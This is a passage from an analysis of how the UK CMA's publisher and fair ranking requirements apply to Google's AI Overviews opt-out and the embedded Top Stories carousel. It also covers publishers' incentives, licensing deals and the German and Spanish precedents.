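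Publishers could also point to the notes, where the CMA says a site that opts out shouldn't lose "features such as snippets". The words "such as" leave room for other features, and a Top Stories card is at least as valuable as a line of text below a link. However, the CMA is explaining there what Google may not do outside its AI features, so the passage helps an excluded site that loses its standalone place in Top Stories much more than one that loses a card embedded in an AI feature.

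The CMA interprets the duty to let the controls evolve mainly as a duty to extend them to new AI features, which makes it less useful to a publisher that wants to keep its placement. On that interpretation, Google could say it has done what the CMA asked by applying the opt-out to everything inside an AI Overview, including the carousel. A publisher could still argue that once Google puts an older feature inside an AI Overview, the control should evolve to let sites refuse the AI-written summary and keep the older feature.

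### Why Google's reasons matter

Even outside AI features, the rule doesn't cover every disadvantage. Google would break it by trying to stop publishers from using the controls or by penalising them for using them. The CMA's notes refer to ranking signals and display changes "whose purpose" is to disadvantage sites that opt out.

The CMA's January draft was stricter than the final version. It would have barred Google from displaying a site's content differently outside AI features depending on whether the site had opted out, whatever the reason. The draft notes covered any change in presentation that could reduce clicks, while the final notes cover only changes meant to reduce them. Neither version covers results inside AI features, so neither would protect a site's place in the embedded carousel.

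Google can give an innocent explanation for moving Top Stories. It said in May that the carousel was meant to help readers choose an article. It can also point out that the "exclude" option removes links from AI features for every site that chooses it. To prove a breach of paragraph 9, the CMA would probably need evidence that Google also wanted to discourage opting out, such as internal documents, which the CMA has legal powers to demand.

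The final decision is slightly more helpful to publishers. In it, the CMA writes that Google must not undermine the controls by displaying a publisher's content differently outside AI features when the publisher uses them, and it doesn't mention purpose. The notes are also not conclusive, because they set out the CMA's interpretation of the rule rather than the rule itself. But a publisher relying on the decision would still have to overcome the exception for AI features.

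The CMA also accepts that Google may not be able to prevent every indirect effect on its ranking systems. For example, suppose those systems used clicks to estimate which outlets readers prefer. A site that opted out would get fewer clicks from AI Overviews, so it might later rank lower in standalone Top Stories too, even if Google never used the opt-out as a ranking signal. This allowance doesn't excuse the loss of an embedded card, which would be a direct effect of the opt-out, but it does leave the protection for standalone carousels incomplete.

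Google is also allowed to promote the benefits of staying in its AI features and to negotiate with publishers over their use of the controls. It could therefore tell newsrooms that AI Overviews now offer prominent headline cards, or pay a newspaper not to opt out. Being allowed to advertise a benefit doesn't necessarily let Google create one by moving an existing placement, but it does make it harder to read paragraph 9 as a broad ban on incentives.

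On balance, these points favour Google under the publisher requirement. Although the requirement's purpose supports publishers, its wording excludes AI features, and Google can give a plausible reason for the carousel that is unrelated to punishment.

### Why there is one control for all the AI features

Several respondents to the consultation anticipated part of this problem and asked for separate controls for AI Overviews, AI Mode and any future features. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, and the Professional Publishers Association warned that Google could bundle the features. A publisher might feel it had to stay in AI Overviews because they are so prominent, and would then have to accept the other features too.

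Google replied that Search is an integrated product and that AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work as one experience. The CMA accepted that separate controls could be effective but declined to require them. It thought they might be more burdensome and that too many choices could make it harder for publishers to decide. It also said it hadn't seen evidence that publishers needed separate controls to make a meaningful choice.

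The CMA published that decision about six weeks before Google confirmed that Top Stories was live inside AI Overviews on phones in the US. The embedded carousel gives publishers a specific reason to want one part of Google's AI features without the rest, which is the kind of evidence the CMA said it lacked.

But a separate switch for each feature wouldn't solve this problem. If a newspaper could leave AI Mode but stay in AI Overviews, Google could still use the newspaper's reporting in the summary above the carousel. To keep its headline card but keep its reporting out of the summary, the newspaper would need a control that separates links from grounding within the same AI Overview.

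Many respondents wanted Google to go further and use separate crawlers to collect pages for Search and for AI. The CMA judged this about as effective but more costly. Separate crawlers might not have settled the Top Stories question either, because Google would still have had to decide whether an article collected for Search could appear as a card inside an AI Overview.

The control for single pages will help a little. From March, a newspaper should be able to opt out one exclusive investigation and keep its other reports eligible for embedded carousels. Google first told the CMA that such a control would mean constantly recrawling pages, which would burden both Google and publishers. It later confirmed that the control was feasible but needed nine months. The newspaper would still face the same choice for the investigation, and could lose a card for the story it most wants people to read.

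The CMA could require finer controls later, because it has to keep the requirement under review. Some respondents told it that publishers might feel unable to opt out in practice because AI Overviews are so prominent. The CMA promised to monitor the effects and, if necessary, bring forward measures to secure "a fair exchange of value".

### What the fair ranking requirement adds

On 17 June the CMA imposed a broader requirement through its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. Google may not take into account whether a publisher has opted out of Google's AI features in Search when it ranks or presents organic results for people in the UK, including results "within search generative AI features". The rule has no purpose test, so Google would break it by using the opt-out in a ranking decision for any reason.

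The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* explicitly include organic results in Top Stories within the requirement's scope. They separately include organic results in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The notes don't describe a Top Stories carousel inside an AI Overview, but the requirement probably covers that too, since it covers organic results in both features.

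Suppose a newspaper has opted out, and its film review would otherwise rank third in a carousel embedded in an AI feature. Google removes the review because of the opt-out and moves the fourth article up. Read literally, the requirement forbids this, because Google has taken the opt-out into account when ranking organic results within an AI feature.

The literal reading could also apply to the ordinary source links in an AI Overview. Google would then have to ignore the opt-out when choosing those links, even though the publisher requirement obliges it to let sites withhold their content. The CMA says the two requirements don't conflict, so it can't have intended this result.

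Google could resolve the conflict by arguing that an excluded site has withdrawn its pages from the AI feature, so there is nothing there to rank. The fair ranking rule would still matter inside AI Overviews, because it also bars Google from considering whether a site has opted out of services outside Search. For example, Google couldn't drop a newspaper from AI Overviews for blocking Google-Extended. But the rule wouldn't protect the newspaper's headline card if the newspaper chose "exclude".

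Publishers could argue instead that the opt-out the CMA requires applies to training and grounding. Google would have to stop giving the film review to the model, but would still have to rank the review's headline card like any other organic result. This reading would let both requirements apply.

Both readings are reasonable, and the CMA's final decision doesn't choose between them. Some respondents had asked the CMA to explicitly ban Google from considering whether a publisher had chosen to be included in AI features. The CMA replied in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that the existing text already covered this, but it didn't discuss what happens inside those features. The publishers' reading is somewhat stronger for cards that aren't sources for the AI answer, and much weaker for an article that appears both as a card and as a source.

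The table compares the two requirements for results shown in the UK.

| What Google might do | Publisher requirement, from 3 December | Fair ranking requirement, from 17 December |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a site lower in standalone carousels because it opted out | Barred | Barred |
| Remove a site's snippets from ordinary results because it opted out | Barred | Barred |
| Leave an excluded site out of an embedded carousel | Probably allowed | Unclear |
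| Move more carousels into AI Overviews for all sites | Probably allowed, unless the purpose is to deter opting out | Probably allowed, if Google uses objective and non-discriminatory criteria |
| Pay a publisher to stay in AI features | Allowed | Not barred, but Google can't rank the publisher higher because of the deal |

The fair ranking requirement exempts new search features for up to six months. Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association said the exemption gives Google "too much room", according to Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent*. But it only suspends Google's duty to judge its own products and other companies' products by the same criteria, so the rule on opt-outs still applies. A separate exclusion covers tests on a small share of British searches before a formal launch, so Google might not have to follow the opt-out rule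 while it tests a new version of the Top Stories carousel.

### A duty to explain what the opt-out does

Publishers may have a stronger claim to an explanation of how opting out affects their placement than to the placement itself. The publisher requirement obliges Google to publish clear information about the "effect and scope" of its controls, and the CMA expects this to include important exceptions and limitations. Newsrooms would want to know whether one effect of opting out is losing their place in embedded carousels.

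Google may withhold commercial information if publishing it could significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but it has to tell the CMA what it has left out and why. The CMA says Google can't withhold information on the grounds that it might affect a publisher's decision to opt out. As of 1 December, Google hadn't said whether sites that opt out lose their place in Top Stories. If it still hasn't, a publisher can reasonably argue that Google's help page falls short of the requirement, even if the answer is that they do.

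Google must supply separate figures for AI features. If it removes headline cards because they belong to an AI feature, it should presumably count clicks on those cards in its AI report.

In its short summary, *The publisher conduct requirement*, the CMA says that Google may not penalise publishers "in the rest of Search", but it is still unclear whether this covers the embedded carousel. The CMA added the summary on 4 August. As of September, it was the only update listed on the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) page. According to the summary, publishers can send evidence to the CMA by email or through a trade association.

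Google also has to report to the CMA on its compliance every six months in the first year. The reports must include data on how publishers use each control, and the CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version. If the CMA has concerns, it can demand information, commission an expert report or open an investigation.

From 17 December, publishers will have another way to raise the issue if Google changes its ranking policies. Google will have to give at least 30 business days' notice of a change that sites can act on, such as a new rule that sites that have opted out lose a placement unless they opt back in. If at least 50 publishers give feedback through Google's official process within 30 business days of the change taking full effect, Google must pass the details to the CMA. The CMA counts a company's separate brands as separate publishers, so a large newspaper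 group could supply many of the 50. The process doesn't cover complaints only about how one site ranks against another.

### The European Union and the United States

In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition rules. The investigation overlaps with the opt-out, but it began six months before Top Stories appeared inside AI Overviews. The CMA says it will consider developments in other jurisdictions as it monitors the publisher requirement, so a European decision on how Google ties AI features to Search could influence the UK rules. The investigation alone doesn't give publishers a right to a place in Top Stories.

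The US Justice Department's monopoly case is only indirectly relevant. It revealed Google's internal list of options for publisher controls, but it began long before the embedded carousel existed. The fair ranking requirement, which gives publishers their best argument about embedded cards, doesn't apply to results shown to readers in the United States.

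## How are publishers deciding, and does the opt-out give them a real choice?

Most news publishers appear to be waiting. As of 1 December, no named news publisher seems to have said publicly that it had opted out, and several wanted click data before deciding. The opt-out gives publishers real control over how Google uses their pages, but a publisher that opts out alone gains little bargaining power, because Google can usually write a similar answer from other outlets' reporting. Some publishers also have deals with Google that reportedly depend on their not opting out.

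### The case for opting out

A publisher that opts out stops Google from using its articles to write answers that may replace a visit to its site. This matters most to outlets that sell subscriptions or publish things readers can't find elsewhere. In June, Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* suggested that such outlets might be tempted to try opting out, while those that depend on advertising could tolerate far less loss of Google traffic.

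Suppose a newspaper loses 7,000 visits a month by opting out, and every 1,000 visits earn £15 from advertising. It loses £105 a month, which 11 extra subscribers paying £10 a month would cover. A newspaper without subscriptions could not make up the loss this way. But a newspaper with subscriptions could lose more than the advertising money, because some of the lost visitors might have subscribed. Agarwal and Sen point out that visits from search help publishers turn occasional readers into subscribers.

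Some readers may also come back through ordinary links. This possibly happened in the one-site test that Southern reported, but no news publisher has published a similar result.

A publisher that can't refuse to supply its articles has little bargaining power. Owen Meredith, who runs public policy at the Daily Mail and led the News Media Association until May, told a panel at Press Gazette's AI Summit in London that publishers should be looking to use their right to opt out. He thought their bargaining power would depend on how the opt-out worked alongside the CMA's fair ranking requirement.

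Eugene Huang went further on the same panel, saying it would be a "travesty" if none of the publishers present opted out (Tobitt, July 2026, *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out*). He said the CMA would be watching how the industry responded, and that publishers that didn't experiment now might find it too late in 18 or 36 months, when their traffic could be collapsing.

The timing argument is reasonable if AI features supply a growing share of publishers' remaining traffic, since opting out would then mean giving up a larger share each year. It is weaker if Google traffic collapses, because a publisher with few Google readers has little to lose by opting out.

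Huang has an interest in the outcome because he co-founded ProRata, which promises to share revenue with publishers based on how much each AI answer uses their content. Publishers that refuse to give Google their content for free are more likely to want what ProRata sells. ProRata also sponsored the panel. Meredith's support wasn't entirely independent either, since the Daily Mail was an early investor in ProRata.

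Stuart Forrest, formerly head of audience development at the magazine publisher Bauer, told Digiday of another concern about low uptake. He feared that Google would cite it as proof that publishers were happy with AI search, even if they had stayed in because they lacked data and were afraid of losing ground to competitors. If he is right, a publisher that opts out helps the others by showing that the industry objects, but risks losing ground itself.

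### The case for staying in

Carly Steven, who directs ecommerce and commercial editorial at the Daily Mail, argued for staying visible at a Digiday event in October. "It does still matter that we're on the surfaces where users are," Steven said, as quoted by Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*. This is compatible with Meredith's remark, because the same newspaper can want the right to leave and still have reasons not to use it. Product recommendations earn money when readers find them while shopping, so being absent from a prominent part of Google would cost Steven's department money.

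Google has also made staying in more attractive by giving links in AI Overviews and AI Mode more prominence and adding carousels of timely articles. The carousels give priority to outlets that readers have selected through Preferred Sources, a feature whose use Google says has grown sevenfold this year. An outlet that many readers have selected could lose some of that advantage by opting out.

Before the control existed, Rahul Jain, who runs the marketing company Noble, argued that opting out would hurt most publishers more than it helped, according to Search Engine Journal. Jain reasoned that a site that opts out removes itself from where people are looking without protecting itself from AI Overviews. Noble sells services that help brands appear in AI answers, so Jain's commercial interest is opposite to Huang's.

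Shepard has a less obvious incentive, if any, to overstate the harm of opting out. After opting out a marketing site, Shepard concluded that links in Google's AI answers were significantly more important than expected. A news site could get a different result, but this is one of the few opinions on either side based on using the opt-out control.

### What publishers had done by late 2026

When the CMA imposed its requirement in June, Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent publishers, called the option "nonsensical" and doubted that anyone would use it. He wanted publishers to be able to stop Google from training on their content and from using their sites to generate answers. The control Google released does more of what he wanted than the "light switch" he described. It also ends grounding in Search, but it doesn't stop training.

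Other publishers objected mainly to the lack of information. Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, told Digiday that Reuters could decide "very quickly" with enough data, but would otherwise evaluate the option carefully and probably run tests. Thomas Lue Lytzen of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet expected many publishers to stay in because "they fear the unknown".

Little had changed by the autumn. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, which owns the product-review site Trusted Reviews. Publishers didn't want to switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it brought. Dicker can speak directly only for his own company, and "everyone" is probably an exaggeration, but no publisher had announced that it was opting out.

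Josh Muncke, who leads generative AI work at The Economist, said in the autumn that his team hadn't tested the controls and wanted to make "more structured, data-driven calls". In the summer he had described the CMA's ruling as another way to "test and experiment", so The Economist seems interested but cautious. The autumn comments come from a Digiday report that Abu-Fadel summarised for The Media Copilot, a site about AI in journalism where some articles are drafted by AI and edited by people.

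Dicker expected Google to add the click data shortly before Black Friday, when publishers that earn commission from shopping would be reluctant to risk their visibility. Google added it on 1 December, four days after Black Friday. Missing data is no longer a good reason to wait, but a site that depends on product reviews may still prefer to delay any test until after Christmas.

It is too early to know whether the data will change many publishers' decisions. A publisher might find that AI features send it so few readers that it would lose little by opting out, or too many to give up. An unnamed head of search at a large lifestyle publisher told Digiday in June that Google was probably withholding click data because the numbers were low. If they are low for most publishers, the new figures could encourage some of them to opt out.

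Publishers have considered much more drastic steps than opting out. An unnamed executive who attended a private meeting between Google and about 80 large publishers told Digiday that "pretty much everyone" had modelled removing their sites from Google's index altogether. Modelling this doesn't commit them to doing it, but it suggests that the publishers who stay in AI Overviews have at least thought about leaving.

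### Deals that make leaving more expensive

Google pays some publishers through two pilot programmes. In one, it features AI-written overviews of participating outlets' articles in Google News and the Gemini chatbot. The initial partners Google announced in December 2025 included The Washington Post and The Guardian (Gehan, *Google Strikes Tough Negotiating Stance With Publishers on AI Licensing*). The Financial Times joined Google's AI deals in early 2026, Tobitt reported. In October, Google acknowledged that it was paying the news outlets in its programme for articles it uses to build AI features, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026).

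Google asks publishers that join the News pilot for broad rights, which could include training its models on their articles. PYMNTS's *Google Tells Publishers to Share Content for AI or Lose Fees* (2026) attributes this to a report in The Information that cited an unnamed source. Publishers that decline will eventually lose the annual fee Google now pays them to feature their articles in Google News. Google plans to end that older scheme, so the loss isn't necessarily a penalty for refusing, though it has the same effect on a newspaper's budget.

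The other programme, the "AI contribution pilot", pays publishers when Google judges that their content has contributed significantly to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes a Search Console panel that shows a monthly payment but not how Google calculated it. Google has approached at least dozens of publishers, and the scheme has appealed more to small and mid-sized ones. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reports that about 100 are being paid.

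Publishers can leave the contribution pilot at any time. But a publisher that stays in the pilot and chooses "exclude" in Search Console would presumably earn nothing from AI Overviews or AI Mode, because Google could no longer use its articles to ground answers there, though it might still earn something from Gemini. So the pilot discourages opting out even without a clause that forbids it.

Some deals may require publishers to stay in AI Overviews. Tobitt wrote in July that Google had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out. It isn't public which contracts include this condition, and The Guardian, The Washington Post and the Financial Times may not have agreed to it. Any publisher that has agreed would lose the payment as well as traffic by opting out.

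### Why it is hard to leave alone

Search Engine Land, a trade site for search marketers, points out that if the travel company Expedia opted out, people would still plan holidays and Google would show them another company. News publishers face the same problem, but they also supply the reporting that AI Overviews depend on, so the Overviews might get worse if enough publishers opted out.

A small invented example shows how the two effects compete. Ten similar newspapers cover the same stories, and people make 1,000 searches about them. When all ten stay in, their ordinary links get 300 clicks and their links in AI Overviews get 100, so each newspaper gets 40 clicks. The example makes these assumptions:

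- The newspapers that stay in share the 100 AI clicks equally.
- Each newspaper that leaves makes the Overviews a little less useful, and 30 more clicks go to ordinary links.
- All ten newspapers share the clicks on ordinary links equally, whether they have left or not.

| Newspapers that opt out | Clicks for each one that leaves | Clicks for each one that stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 |
| 1 | 33 | 44 |
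| 4 | 42 | 59 |
| 5 | 45 | 65 |
| 10 | 60 | – |

If one newspaper opts out, it gains 3 clicks from ordinary links and loses 10 from AI Overviews, so it falls from 40 clicks to 33. Its rivals each rise to 44, because they get its AI clicks and also benefit from the slightly weaker Overviews.

If all ten newspapers leave, each gets 60 clicks and the total rises from 400 to 600. That increase is close to the difference the randomised experiment found between searches with and without an AI Overview. Even if only four leave together, each gets 42 clicks, slightly more than before.

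But the agreement would be hard to keep. When three newspapers have left, a fourth gets 53 clicks if it stays and 42 if it leaves too. The newspapers face a prisoner's dilemma, because each gets more clicks by staying in, whatever the others do, although all ten would be better off if they all left.

Publishers at the July summit similarly worried that some of them might break ranks on licensing, either for quick money or for fear of missing out. Huang mentioned reports that OpenAI wanted to sign the top two publishers in each market and leave out the rest. SPUR, a coalition of more than 30 news publishers that The Economist was joining, is working on a standard for how AI companies report their use of publishers' content. That is much less than organising a joint withdrawal, which could also raise competition-law problems because the publishers are competitors.

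### Where the example could fail

The example depends most on the assumption that Overviews get worse as newspapers leave. Google could replace the ten newspapers with broadcasters, press releases, forums or smaller sites that repeat their reporting. If readers found the replacements just as good, ordinary links would still get 300 clicks, and each newspaper would get 30 after all ten left, down from 40. Leaving together helps them only if it raises ordinary clicks by more than a third.

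Opting out might also do little damage until most publishers have done it. Google may need only two or three good sources to summarise the news of a resignation, so it could lose the first seven of ten publishers without any effect on the summary. A group of four would then lose by leaving, and opting out would help publishers only if nearly all of them took part.

Real newspapers aren't interchangeable either. One with an exclusive investigation might weaken the Overview a lot by leaving, at least until others rewrote the story. In the example, a newspaper would gain from being the only one to leave if doing so raised its own ordinary clicks by more than 10. That could happen with a restaurant review whose verdict no other site has, but is much less likely with a report of a press conference that 30 outlets attended.

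Another doubtful assumption is that people who get a poor answer click a newspaper's link. Some would give up, and others would ask a different chatbot. Publishers also want more than clicks. A newspaper may prefer 33 visitors to its site over 40 if it thinks AI summaries lead people to expect free news, and a newspaper with a licensing deal has to consider the payment too.

If Shehata is right that excluded sites lose their cards, the embedded Top Stories carousel means a newspaper that opts out alone loses more clicks. Suppose the carousel brings the ten newspapers another 100 clicks, shared equally by those that stay in. Each would start with 50 clicks, and one that opted out alone would still get 33, so it would lose 17 clicks instead of 7. If all ten opted out, Google might have to bring back the standalone carousel, and the newspapers could recover some of those clicks.

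### What happened in Germany and Spain

Publishers have withdrawn from Google features before. In Germany, one company did so largely on its own, while in Spain every publisher lost a Google service at once.

In 2013, Germany gave press publishers a right to charge for the use of excerpts from their articles. Google declined to pay, and in October 2014 it said it would show only headlines for publishers that didn't let it use excerpts and thumbnails for free. Axel Springer, which publishes Bild and Die Welt, withheld permission for four of its sites, including welt.de. About two weeks later it reported that the sites' traffic from Google's search results had fallen by almost 40% and their traffic from Google News by almost 80%. It then let Google show the excerpts for free.

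Spain passed a law that required news aggregators to pay for excerpts and didn't let publishers waive the fee. Google closed Google News in Spain in December 2014, shortly before the law took effect, and reopened it only in 2022. Spanish newspapers still appeared in ordinary search results while it was closed.

Calzada and Gil (2020), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, studied both events by comparing the change in visits at affected outlets with the change over the same period at unaffected outlets (a difference-in-differences design). The closure reduced daily visits to Spanish news outlets by between 8% and 14%, and outlets with fewer visits lost proportionately more. In Germany, they found no significant effect on the outlets that withheld permission as a group, but visits to Axel Springer's affected outlets fell by 8%.

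That 8% covers visits from every source, so it is compatible with the company's much larger figures. If a site gets a fifth of its visits from Google search, a 40% fall in those visits reduces its total by 8%.

*The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pal, 2021) compared readers in Spain who had used Google News with similar readers who hadn't, before and after Google News closed there. The former users read about 20% less news overall, and their page views on publishers' own sites fell by about 10%. Small publishers suffered most of that loss, while large ones saw no significant change. Readers replaced some of what they had found through Google News, but read less breaking news and fewer stories that their favourite outlets didn't cover well.

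Axel Springer's experience supports the pessimistic half of the payoff example, since the large publisher left, lost readers and soon returned. The Spanish results look worse for collective withdrawal, because visits fell even though every publisher was out of Google News and no rival could take the missing links.

The comparison with Spain has limits. Google News mainly showed headlines, short excerpts and links, so readers usually had to click to get the story, but an AI Overview can answer the question by itself. Closing Google News removed a source of visits to newspapers, whereas hiding AI Overviews in the randomised experiment increased clicks to outside sites. If a joint withdrawal made Google show fewer Overviews, publishers could therefore gain traffic, unlike those in Spain.

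The German sites also lost the text and pictures beside their headlines in Google's results, so their case is closer to using nosnippet than to opting out. A site that chooses "exclude" today keeps its ordinary snippets and should lose less than Axel Springer's 40%.

The embedded carousel is a set of headlines and links, so it resembles Google News more than the AI summary above it does. The Spanish evidence is a better guide for that part of the page, and it suggests that readers who no longer see a newspaper's card won't always go looking for the newspaper. Small outlets have the most reason to worry, because readers can go directly to a large newspaper they already know but may never have heard of a small one.

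### The argument that the choice is an illusion

Cohen and Davies (2026), in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, argue that the opt-out solves the wrong problem. They see the main harm as AI Overviews keeping readers on Google who would otherwise have visited publishers. They say it is "beside the point" whose articles Google uses to write the Overviews, because the Overviews divert readers either way. Spencer Cohen is at Oxford and Todd Davies is a doctoral student in competition law at University College London. They published the article in April, while the CMA was still considering its requirement.

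Cohen and Davies also deny that the opt-out adds a meaningful choice. Publishers used to have to either supply AI Overviews or leave Google Search. Opting out carries a milder penalty than leaving Search, but Cohen and Davies think it is still commercially unviable. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that extra options make people freer only if they are worth having.

The article cites a marketing agency's finding that sites linked in the AI Overview had almost three times the click-through rate of sites that weren't. This doesn't show how much a site would lose by opting out, because Google tends to link to pages that fit the search well, and people would be more likely to click those pages anyway. The article also wrongly describes Google-Extended as a control that removes a site from Search. Neither problem affects its central point that an Overview still diverts readers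 after one site has left it.

Their best example is a newspaper that has opted out and spends years investigating a politician. Its rivals report the findings without adding anything, and Google's Overview links to the rivals, who get the credit for work the newspaper paid for. If the newspaper had stayed in, Google could have used the investigation directly. Either way, Google benefits from reporting it didn't fund, so the newspaper has less reason to pay for the next investigation.

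Cohen and Davies add that an opt-out could skew the content of AI Overviews. Outlets that exist to promote a political cause don't need income from search traffic, so they would stay in for the extra reach. If independent newspapers left, Google would rely more on these political outlets.

The article discloses that Davies was a software engineer at Google from 2016 to 2022. Its argument hardly favours the company, though, because the alternatives he and Cohen discuss are tougher. Regulators could require Google to ask publishers to opt in, order it to withdraw AI Overviews, or make it pay a licence fee. They don't think a fee would be enough by itself, since it might not cover the lost revenue and would make publishers dependent on Google for another source of income.

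An opt-in system might change less than its supporters hope. In the payoff example, each newspaper gets more clicks with its links in the Overviews, so each would opt in. The default matters more for small sites whose owners never open Search Console, and Cohen and Davies cite research showing that people tend to stick with defaults. Reuters and The Economist have clearly thought about the choice, so inertia doesn't explain why they hadn't opted out. Will Hayter, who leads the CMA's work on digital markets, called the debate overblown and said Google could comply with either system.

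Agarwal and Sen warn in ProMarket of a "participation dilemma". If appearing in AI Overviews helped a site's ordinary ranking over time, a site that opted out would lose more than the clicks from those overviews. Google says it doesn't use the opt-out as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search, so any such effect would have to be indirect. Agarwal and Sen also doubt that an opt-out alone would restore traffic. Their preferred remedies include more prominent source links, which, unlike a payment for each citation, could preserve visits.

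### Whether control improves bargaining

The CMA cites Cohen and Davies among the consultation respondents who said publishers might feel unable to opt out in practice. It replied that the requirement would still help to address the imbalance of bargaining power. A publisher that can withhold its articles from the AI features without leaving Search has something to offer in a negotiation, which gives Google more reason to make staying in worthwhile.

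The regulator expects controls for single pages to strengthen this effect. Many sites could bear to withhold some articles but not others, so more of them would be able to use the control. Page-level controls are a sensible response to the payoff example, because withholding an article is most likely to weaken an Overview when the article is exclusive. They don't stop rivals from repeating the findings.

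The bargaining power a publisher gains from the opt-out depends on how much Google would lose without its content. Google would probably lose very little if the publisher were one newspaper covering the same events as dozens of others, but it could lose much more if the publisher were a specialist with few substitutes. Cohen and Davies predict that opt-outs would make AI Overviews less accurate, especially on specialist subjects, and count this among the remedy's harms. That loss of accuracy would also give publishers leverage, so if they are right, the opt-out could affect bargaining more than the rest of their argument implies.

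Google is willing to pay for some content, but not necessarily because of the opt-out. It announced its first AI-related payments to news publishers in December 2025, before the CMA proposed the requirement. Publishers that are paid may not get a fair price, especially when Google alone decides how much an article contributed. Agarwal and Sen think large publishers may be able to negotiate licensing deals while small ones can't, which could concentrate money and visibility among companies that already have plenty of both.

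David Buttle, who founded SPUR, thinks Google's strategy is to send publishers enough traffic that they choose to stay in its AI products without being offered anything else. He also thinks publishers may hesitate to opt out because the same control covers Discover, as Abu-Fadel reports. Buttle is describing Google's motives from outside the company, and Google could equally be making links more prominent because readers want them. His coalition also represents publishers that would like to be paid.

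Judging by the payoff example, the strategy could work even if Google sent the newspapers few AI clicks. With all ten newspapers in, each gets 10 clicks from AI Overviews and would gain only 3 ordinary clicks if it left on its own. Google could cut the newspapers' combined AI clicks from 100 to 31, and each would still do slightly better by staying. Each would then get about 33 clicks in total, compared with 60 if they all left and the Overviews became much less useful.
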